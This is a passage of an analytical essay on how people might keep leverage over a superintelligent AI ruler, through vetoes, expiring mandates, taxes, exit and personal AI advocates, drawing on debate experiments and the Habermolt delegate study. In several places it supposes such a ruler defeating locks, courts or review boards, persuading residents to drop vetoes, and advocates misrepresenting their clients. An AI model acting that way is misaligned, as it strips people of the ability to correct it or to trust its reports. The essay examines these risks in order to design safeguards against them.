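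Clark and colleagues use their game to refine the theory. They expect oil's political effect to depend on its share of a government's income, not on how much oil the government has, because a government that also relies on people who could move their money elsewhere must still please them. They also expect oil to keep dictatorships in place without necessarily ending democracies. In their view, Norway, Canada and Britain remained democratic because voters could already hold their governments to account when the oil money arrived.

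The evidence that oil wealth sustains dictatorship, a theory known as the resource curse, is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Smith and Waldner accept that most published studies support it, but the studies define and measure the curse differently, and few can separate the effect of oil from other possible causes of dictatorship. Mexico and Indonesia were oil-producing dictatorships that became democracies. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have generally become democratic while the Middle East's have not, and the record in Africa and Southeast Asia is mixed. Smith and Waldner conclude that any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere, oil may have helped some new democracies last.

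Supporters of the comparison also sometimes exaggerate how poor the citizens of oil states are. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are fairly rich countries whose governments pay for their citizens' schools and hospitals but do not let them choose their rulers. Their example is probably the more useful warning for people under a well-meaning superintelligence, who might live comfortably and still have no way to make the ruler change its mind.

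Every oil state has depended on its people to some degree. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but he still needed Iranians to pump the oil and to fire on crowds. He had no independent social class behind him, and a revolution overthrew him in 1979. Oil states therefore can't show what would happen under a ruler that needed nobody. They do suggest that even partly reducing a ruler's dependence on its people can matter in some places, and that the result varies greatly with a country's existing institutions.

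### A ruler that cares about people

One reply is that a ruler can value people without needing them. Parents do not need their small children's labour, but they do not ignore them. A ruler that wanted people around for their own sake would have a high L even if machines did all the work.

In the game, a government that wants people around can still ignore them. When L is 3 and the citizen can't leave, the government gets 4 by ignoring her and 3 by giving way. It doesn't need to please her because she will stay either way. It would help her if the government cared how her life went, but the game leaves out that motive.

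Suppose the ruler values its own payoff plus w times the citizen's payoff. Ignoring her is then worth 1 + L − wc to the ruler, and giving way is worth L + w(1 − c). Giving way is better whenever w is above 1, however small L is and even if she can't leave. But a ruler that cared this much would be unlikely to have taken the benefit unless it had misjudged what she would lose.

The ruler in the valley gains nothing for itself by moving the town, and it wants to know if it has made a mistake. It has a reason to listen to the residents because it cares about them, but they have no way to pressure it if it listens and still thinks it is right.

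Hunger strikes could still give people some leverage over a ruler that does not need them but cares about them. If two hundred residents refused food until the ruler dropped a plan, it would have to weigh their suffering against the plan even if it thought they were wrong. But the tactic works equally well for bad causes. Giving in once would also invite more hunger strikes, so the ruler might refuse on principle, or use its skill at persuasion to talk the strikers into eating.

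Nobody could force the ruler to care about its subjects. If its concern weakened, or rested on a mistaken idea of welfare from the start, people would have nothing else to rely on.

### Vetoes

People might instead build leverage into the ruler's constitution, so that it needed their agreement even if it did not need their work. Holmes sees something like this in disputes over data centres, which need land, water, electricity and local permission. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed building one in their own area, and 48% of Americans strongly opposed it. Residents can therefore bargain with an industry that has little use for their labour.

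Holmes also explains that communities could lose this power if a government determined to help the industry seized land, overruled local planning decisions or took emergency control of the electricity grid. Communities could then no longer bargain by withholding permission, because the industry would not need it.

A legal veto against a superintelligent ruler would have the same weakness in a worse form. A human court could order the bulldozers in the valley to stop, but if the ruler controlled both the bulldozers and the police, it could decide whether to obey. Engineers could try to enforce the veto physically, for example with machinery that would not start until enough residents had turned their keys, but the lock would have to withstand a system better at engineering than the people who built it.

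If the veto held only while more than half of the residents objected, the ruler could end it without breaking the lock by persuading enough of them to drop their objections.

Designers could instead build a ruler that treated the residents' veto as binding even when it was sure they were mistaken. The residents would again depend on the ruler's motives, but the designers would need to get only one rule right rather than a complete account of what is good for people. They could test whether the ruler obeyed vetoes on small matters before trusting it with large ones. They would also need to stop the ruler from winning every vote by persuasion.

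### Authority that expires

A related idea is to make the ruler's authority lapse unless people renew it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes clauses that automatically end governments' emergency AI systems, and independent review boards that could revoke permission to use AI.

If a ruler's term expires unless people renew it, its supporters have to organise rather than its opponents. Suppose 45% of people want to keep the ruler, 35% want to remove it and 20% don't vote. The ruler stays if removal requires a majority of the whole population, but goes if renewal requires one. A renewal requirement gives more influence to people who dislike the ruler but are too busy, frightened or discouraged to campaign against it, because their silence no longer helps it stay in power.

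The vote would be a threat only if people could manage without the ruler. E in the game could stand for how much better or worse a whole population would live after dismissing the ruler than if it kept the ruler and accepted the harm. In the first year, human engineers would still know how to run the waterworks. After thirty years, perhaps nobody would, and voting against renewal would mean going without clean water. E would then be negative, and the ruler could ignore people's complaints even if it would step down after losing a vote.

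To make a credible threat to let the ruler's term expire, people would have to keep practising how to manage without it. They might run the water supply, hospitals and courts without the ruler for one month a year, and accept worse service during that month. They would also need someone willing and able to switch the ruler off on the expiry date. A ruler determined to stay could defeat any human board, so an expiry date, like a veto, would mainly protect people from a ruler that accepted such limits but might otherwise govern carelessly.

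Clark and colleagues point out that a government cannot credibly promise to respect people's wishes if it may later stop needing those people. Citizens who still have leverage can demand institutions that will bind the government afterwards. People would therefore have to set up and test vetoes and renewals while the ruler's builders still depended on them for money, electricity and consent.

### Taxes and shares

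Some proposals would give people a claim on the income from machines to replace the leverage they get from working. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a plan by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to tax capital instead of labour and use the money to give citizens ownership as well as wealth.

Irwin and colleagues make a more specific proposal, a "token tax" on the use of AI. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. The government would add a percentage to that price. Because AI companies can misreport how many tokens they process, the cloud companies that run the models would check the count. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without data centres would get a share. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive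 to look after their citizens.

The tax might do little economic damage. People tend to work less when governments tax their wages heavily, but *How to Count AIs* suggests that AI systems may cut back less, because they may have no clear sense of leisure.

Money from AI would not by itself give people leverage, however. A government that replaced income tax with a token tax would depend on AI companies for its revenue, much as an oil state depends on its wells. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the government paid people out of this money, it would gain economic leverage over them. If every family in the valley lived on a monthly payment from the ruler, objecting to the move might feel risky even if the ruler had never threatened to stop paying. Holmes similarly distinguishes people who receive a stipend from people who earn wages, because wage earners can withhold their labor.

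Shares could give residents more leverage than a stipend if the shares carried votes. Suppose residents jointly owned the computers the ruler ran on and could vote to switch some of them off. They would have leverage, but only because their shares amounted to a veto. A share is a claim that a court has to enforce, and if the ruler ran the courts, it would decide whether to honour a claim against itself.

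### Somewhere else to go

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about human leverage, even under a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson uses three economic models, each leaving people in a weaker position than the one before.

If several superintelligences compete and people can move between their territories, each has a reason to take less from its subjects, because it loses the future output of anyone who leaves.

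In the second case, people can't escape, but the AI is patient. Suppose they produce 100 units a year and can keep doing so if the AI takes 40, but can produce nothing more if it takes everything. By the third year, taking 40 a year has yielded 120, more than the 100 it could have seized at the start. A patient AI would therefore leave people enough to keep working.

In the third, the AI has no long-term stake in people, but they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. It can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it pays for them in advance. Thompson adapts this from a model of how people in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits stronger than themselves.

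All of this depends on people producing something that the AI wants and can't get more easily without them. If machines could produce 90 units a year on the same land, an AI that cared only about output would not settle for the 40 it could take from the people living there. Thompson shows that a large difference in strength need not end in disaster, but the ruler in the valley, which does not need human soldiers, might not need human output either.

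Competition between rulers could still help if designers gave rulers another reason to want residents. For example, designers might allot each ruler computing power according to how many people chose to live under it. A ruler would then lose computing power when residents left, even if they had produced nothing, so L would be high by design. A rival superintelligence that stood to gain from their arrival might also be able to protect their right to leave, which no human court or review board could do.

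But the rival rulers might agree not to take each other's residents, or they might fight over them. They could also attract people by persuading them cleverly instead of governing better. And someone would have to control the supply of computing power, and the rulers would have a strong reason to take that control for themselves.

Even if all this worked, it might protect the people who left without correcting the ruler. Suppose 2,000 of the valley's most determined objectors went to a rival's territory. They would escape the plan, and if the ruler lost enough computing power, it might reconsider. If it did not, the other 8,000 residents would still face the planned move. Like the customers who stayed with the Nigerian railway, they would have lost the people most likely to speak up for them.

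## Personal AI advocates

If the valley's most determined objectors leave, each resident who stays might still have an AI advocate, an AI system that represents one person's interests and objections to others. It would find out what its client objects to, put the objection in terms the ruler has to answer, and check the answer. Suppose a resident can say only that she can't bear the thought of the new town. After some questions, her advocate might work out that she is thinking of her parents' graves, find that the ruler's measure of welfare leaves graves out, and ask the ruler what the move would be worth if graves were counted.

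An advocate could also check every claim the ruler makes. This matters because AI persuaders have beaten human experts largely by making more claims than people can check.

### Versions of the proposal

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) write about companies rather than rulers. They expect most people to get their AI agents from the firms that already dominate online search, shopping and messaging. These "platform agents" would serve the firms, for example by steering users towards the firms' products. An "agent advocate" would act only for its user, as a lawyer acts for a client, and would run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

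Advocates would need capable AI models that no platform owns, and computing power that ordinary people can afford. Kapoor and colleagues also want credentials that show who is responsible for each agent, clearinghouses that watch for agents colluding or tricking one another, and regulators who stop platforms from blocking advocates. In the valley, someone other than the ruler would have to provide all this. Advocates that ran on the ruler's computers and that the ruler could alter would be platform agents.

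AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes hypothetical AI proxies that would learn their owners' political views and vote on their behalf, consulting them only when those views were unclear. Millions of proxies might debate and pass laws in one enormous legislature, and others could speak for children, animals and future generations. Kulveit and colleagues, who warned that governments may stop needing their citizens, recommend AI delegates that can represent people faithfully and keep up with the competition that is causing humans to be replaced.

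These proposals leave open how much the AI should decide for itself. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies a distinction from political theory to AI representatives. A delegate acts as the people it represents would, while a trustee does what it thinks best, as Edmund Burke recommended in a speech to his electors in 1774. An advocate that told the ruler "my client wants to stay, but she would be better off moving" would be a trustee. The residents already have a ruler that decides what is best for them, so they need a delegate.

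Advocates would mostly make dissent more informative. They could also add some leverage by helping people organise, which Kapoor and colleagues think users now find too much effort. For example, if neighbours were each waiting for others to object first, their advocates could confer in confidence and announce all the objections at once. But if the ruler doesn't need the valley's work, organising a strike there better won't put more pressure on the ruler. An advocate also can't make the ruler reply. That would take a rule, such as one that halts a plan until the ruler has answered every objection to it, and someone able to enforce that rule.

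### Habermolt

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the first public test of AI delegates, a website of the same name. Each user's agent interviews them in a chat and saves what it learns in a memory file. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those where it thinks it knows the user well enough, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

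Any agent may propose a statement that the whole group might accept, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, in which a statement wins if it beats every other one head to head. If no statement does, the method compares the strength of the victories. The site places each new statement in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents reconsider.

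By the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions, and many of the opinions sounded alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another, and agents with longer memories were no more distinctive. The comparison with interviews is rough because only 33 opinions came from them, but it suggests that the agents often gave a language model's usual view of the subject instead of their user's. Digital twins had much the same problem.

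Delegates can do better when only the combined result matters. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates that had learned how absent voters behaved produced results in line with those from full turnout. Such delegates would help a ruler tally residents' preferences, but would not help a resident with an unusual objection.

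The winning statements tended to be bland. A statement has to stay close to what the agents already agree on to please all of them, and it loses some agents' support as soon as it specifies who must do what by when. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing statements and used AI models to score them. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that agents were most likely to recognise as their own, but these scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single AI model told to be specific scored between 3 and 4 but represented the agents less well.

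In the valley, the residents' agents might all settle on "any move must respect the town's heritage". The ruler could accept that condition and still demolish the town. But the ruler can easily read 10,000 separate objections, so the agents don't need to merge them. Merging is useful when people must act together or when the reader is short of time.

### Why users did not correct their agents

Habermolt's users could edit anything their agent had written, and the site would immediately recalculate the winner. A weekly email showed them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. But only eight of the 91 users who had given an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one.

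Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, attribute the lack of oversight to low stakes, since people have little reason to check an agent when the discussion won't change anything. Residents who were about to lose their homes would presumably pay more attention, but they might still overlook hundreds of smaller decisions where their advocates spoke for them. Correcting an agent on Habermolt also didn't change the opinions it had already given in other discussions.

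Users made few complaints. Several wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" infrastructure instead of "essential". One wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." Another objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent rewrote the opinion to concede the historical point but kept the same conclusion, and the user gave up.

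An agent can also shape a person's opinion before writing it down. Low and Duys describe a parent being interviewed about banning social media for children under 15. The parent leans towards a ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The parent might sincerely approve either opinion afterwards, so letting people correct their agents won't fix this.

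### Whether debate helps people judge

Advocates would also have to help residents judge the ruler's replies. AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem through "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. They hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. A resident who hears only from the ruler would be in that position too, and an advocate could turn the exchange into a debate.

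*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had people answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems had read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19, with judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, with judges chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

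| Human judges' accuracy | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: unread stories | 78%, against 60% without help | 88%, against 60% without help |
| Rahman and colleagues: COVID-19 claims | From 61% to 60% | From 63% to 70% |
| Carro and colleagues: science and technology | From 51% to 49% | From 41% to 58% |

In all three experiments, people were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Quotation may explain much of the large gains in the story experiment, because the AI systems could show judges verified passages from a text the judges hadn't seen. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no such advantage, and people did only about eight points better than a coin toss. An advocate could also exploit debate as easily as the ruler could, by arguing manipulatively. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan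 and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with detective stories in which manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side used them.

Hearing one persuasive adviser can be worse than hearing none. In 140 sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, a judge began with the right answer and an adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge switched to the wrong answer in about half of them. Khan and colleagues, who used AI judges, found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones.

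When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in groups before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. The valley's residents might therefore do best to hear the ruler and an advocate argue, decide separately and then vote.

Residents might prefer to leave the judging to a weaker AI they trust, but the results for AI judges are mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AI models judged stronger ones' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping judges from accepting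 wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

Researchers can look up the answers to most of these questions. Debate might show the residents a mistake in the ruler's flood forecast, but no experiment has shown that it would help them decide whether the graves are worth staying for.

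### Stronger and better-coordinated opponents

An advocate would not be evenly matched with a superintelligent ruler, as the two sides in a debate are when they are copies of the same model, which they usually are. Kulveit (2025) makes a similar point about companies and states in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, although his earlier paper had recommended AI delegates. He argues that if everyone gets an AI representative, institutions will get them too, and will be able to pay for far more computing power.

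Today a person suing a large company can sometimes outsmart it, because the company's thinking is seldom much better than the best thinking of any one person working on the case. AI would remove this limit on the company. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to a company's best model running at full power, though he says nobody has a good theory of how bargaining between AI systems of unequal ability turns out.

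Giving both sides equally capable AI would not be enough, because a company can design all its agents to share information and follow one plan. But the residents' advocates would serve some families who want to leave, some who would leave for more money, and some who wouldn't leave at any price. A ruler could settle with one group at a time until too few objectors remained to keep the school open.

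One reply is that an advocate doesn't have to be as capable as the ruler to find a flaw in the ruler's plan. The program that beat KataGo at Go was a much weaker player overall, but it had trained against KataGo. The residents' advocates would need a similar chance to practise against the ruler, or at least to test its forecasts on thousands of invented towns. The ruler would have to permit this. The advocates could also cooperate against a single plan without agreeing on everything.

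Kulveit still thinks that AI representatives would help at the margin, and that people would be worse off if only institutions had them. But he thinks people also need something like a state that tries to empower its citizens. In the valley, the state is the ruler, so advocates would work best under a ruler that already wanted people to be able to challenge it. Such a ruler might lend advocates computing power and publish its workings, but one that didn't want to be challenged could withhold both.

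### Advocates that share the ruler's blind spots

The easiest way to give people capable advocates would be to build them from the ruler's own model, but those advocates would probably overlook the same objections as the ruler. Suppose the residents have 50 sound objections, and the ruler can see no merit in ten of them. A copy of the ruler would probably miss all ten, while an advocate that also overlooked a fifth of sound objections, but for unrelated reasons, would miss about two of those ten.

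Experiments with panels of AI judges show that variety affects whether discussion makes them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' seven-judge panels, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after discussion when the judges were different models with different personas, but fell from 51% to 48% when they were all copies of one model. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up their answers when they were right than when they were wrong, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels.

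Using another company's model would help only if it made different mistakes from the ruler. Developers train most models on much the same text, and Habermolt's agents sounded alike even when users hosted them elsewhere. Independent models might also be weaker, so residents might have to accept an advocate that understands the ruler's plan less well in order to get one that can see its flaws.

Just as a lawyer can represent a client without agreeing with them, an advocate built from the ruler's model could put the objection about the graves on record in the resident's own words, even if it thought the objection foolish. But the advocate would also have to choose which follow-up questions to ask and when to accept the ruler's answer, and it would probably accept a poor answer if it would have given the same one.

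### Advocates that clients cannot check

An advocate able to match the ruler would also be too capable for its client to supervise. A resident who can't tell whether the ruler's argument is sound can't easily judge her advocate's reply either. Kapoor and colleagues accept that researchers are far from knowing how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company selling loyal agents today might change its mind later.

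Suppose one advocate represents its client's view faithfully 90% of the time but persuades the ruler 20% of the time. A more capable advocate is faithful 50% of the time and persuasive 60% of the time. If each is equally persuasive whether or not it represents its client correctly, 100 objections would turn out as follows.

| | 90% faithful, 20% persuasive | 50% faithful, 60% persuasive |
|---|---|---|
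| Client's real objection succeeds | 18 | 30 |
| Client's real objection fails | 72 | 20 |
| Misrepresented objection succeeds | 2 | 30 |
| Misrepresented objection fails | 8 | 20 |

The capable advocate wins what its client wants in 30 cases, compared with 18 for the weaker one. But it also persuades the ruler of 30 things its client never meant, compared with 2 for the weaker one. If each of those errors does as much harm as a success does good, the capable advocate has no net benefit, while the weaker one has a net benefit equal to 16 successes.

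A client who looked only at results would see 60 wins against 20 and choose the capable advocate. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar danger in the workplace, where teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if what the teams produce no longer reflects human values. They consider deferring to an AI harmful only if the person ends up with distorted beliefs or with values that aren't really their own.

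Correction would be very valuable if clients did enough of it. If they caught four-fifths of the capable advocate's misrepresentations before it spoke, it would be faithful 90% of the time and would win 54 real objections and only 6 false ones. Clients can judge whether a statement matches what they mean much more easily than they can judge a flood forecast. Yet people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently defended choices they had not made, so a resident might well approve an objection she never held.

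A second AI could help by criticising the advocate in front of its client. For example, it might point out that the advocate told the ruler the client would accept double compensation, and ask her whether she ever said so. The client can check such a claim herself, and Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one such critique could be enough. The critic should come from a different developer, or it might make the same mistakes as the advocate.

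### Supported decision-making

People with cognitive disabilities have long faced a version of this problem, because the people who speak for them can easily end up deciding for them. The traditional legal answer was guardianship, in which a court lets someone else decide in the person's best interests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, instead recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. A supporter might explain a lease in plain words or tell a bank clerk what a client's gesture means, but the client makes the decisions.

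Sometimes nobody can find out what a person wants, even after serious efforts. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said helpers should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their own idea of the person's best interests. Some governments disagree. Australia and Canada, for instance, declared that they read the convention as allowing others to decide for a person in some circumstances.

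A superintelligent ruler that decides what is good for the valley is in effect everyone's guardian. Under Article 12, people keep the right to decide even when others reason better. Any support they receive must be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit their circumstances, last no longer than necessary, and undergo regular review by an independent body. An advocate that depended on the ruler for its computing power would have a conflict of interest.

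The rule against unnecessary support also answers a worry in AI Frontiers about political proxies. People form political views partly by arguing with each other, so they could lose the ability to form them if their proxies did all the arguing. An advocate that followed Article 12 would help residents with the hydrology and leave the arguing about the graves to them.

The comparison is imperfect, because other people can usually understand what a human supporter is doing and step in, whereas perhaps no one could follow an exchange between an advocate and the ruler. Even human helpers can replace a person's will without meaning to. In a practice called facilitated communication, helpers steadied the hands of people who spoke little or not at all, many of them autistic, while they typed. The messages were often fluent and moving. In the early 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the typist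 different pictures and asked the typist to name theirs. The typed answer was usually the picture that only the helper had seen. Most helpers had believed that the words came from the typist.

Residents could test their advocates in a similar way. They could choose volunteers with unusual opinions, have them write those opinions down in private, and let the advocates interview them. An advocate would fail if it then told the ruler what a typical resident thinks instead of what its volunteer thinks, however well it argued.
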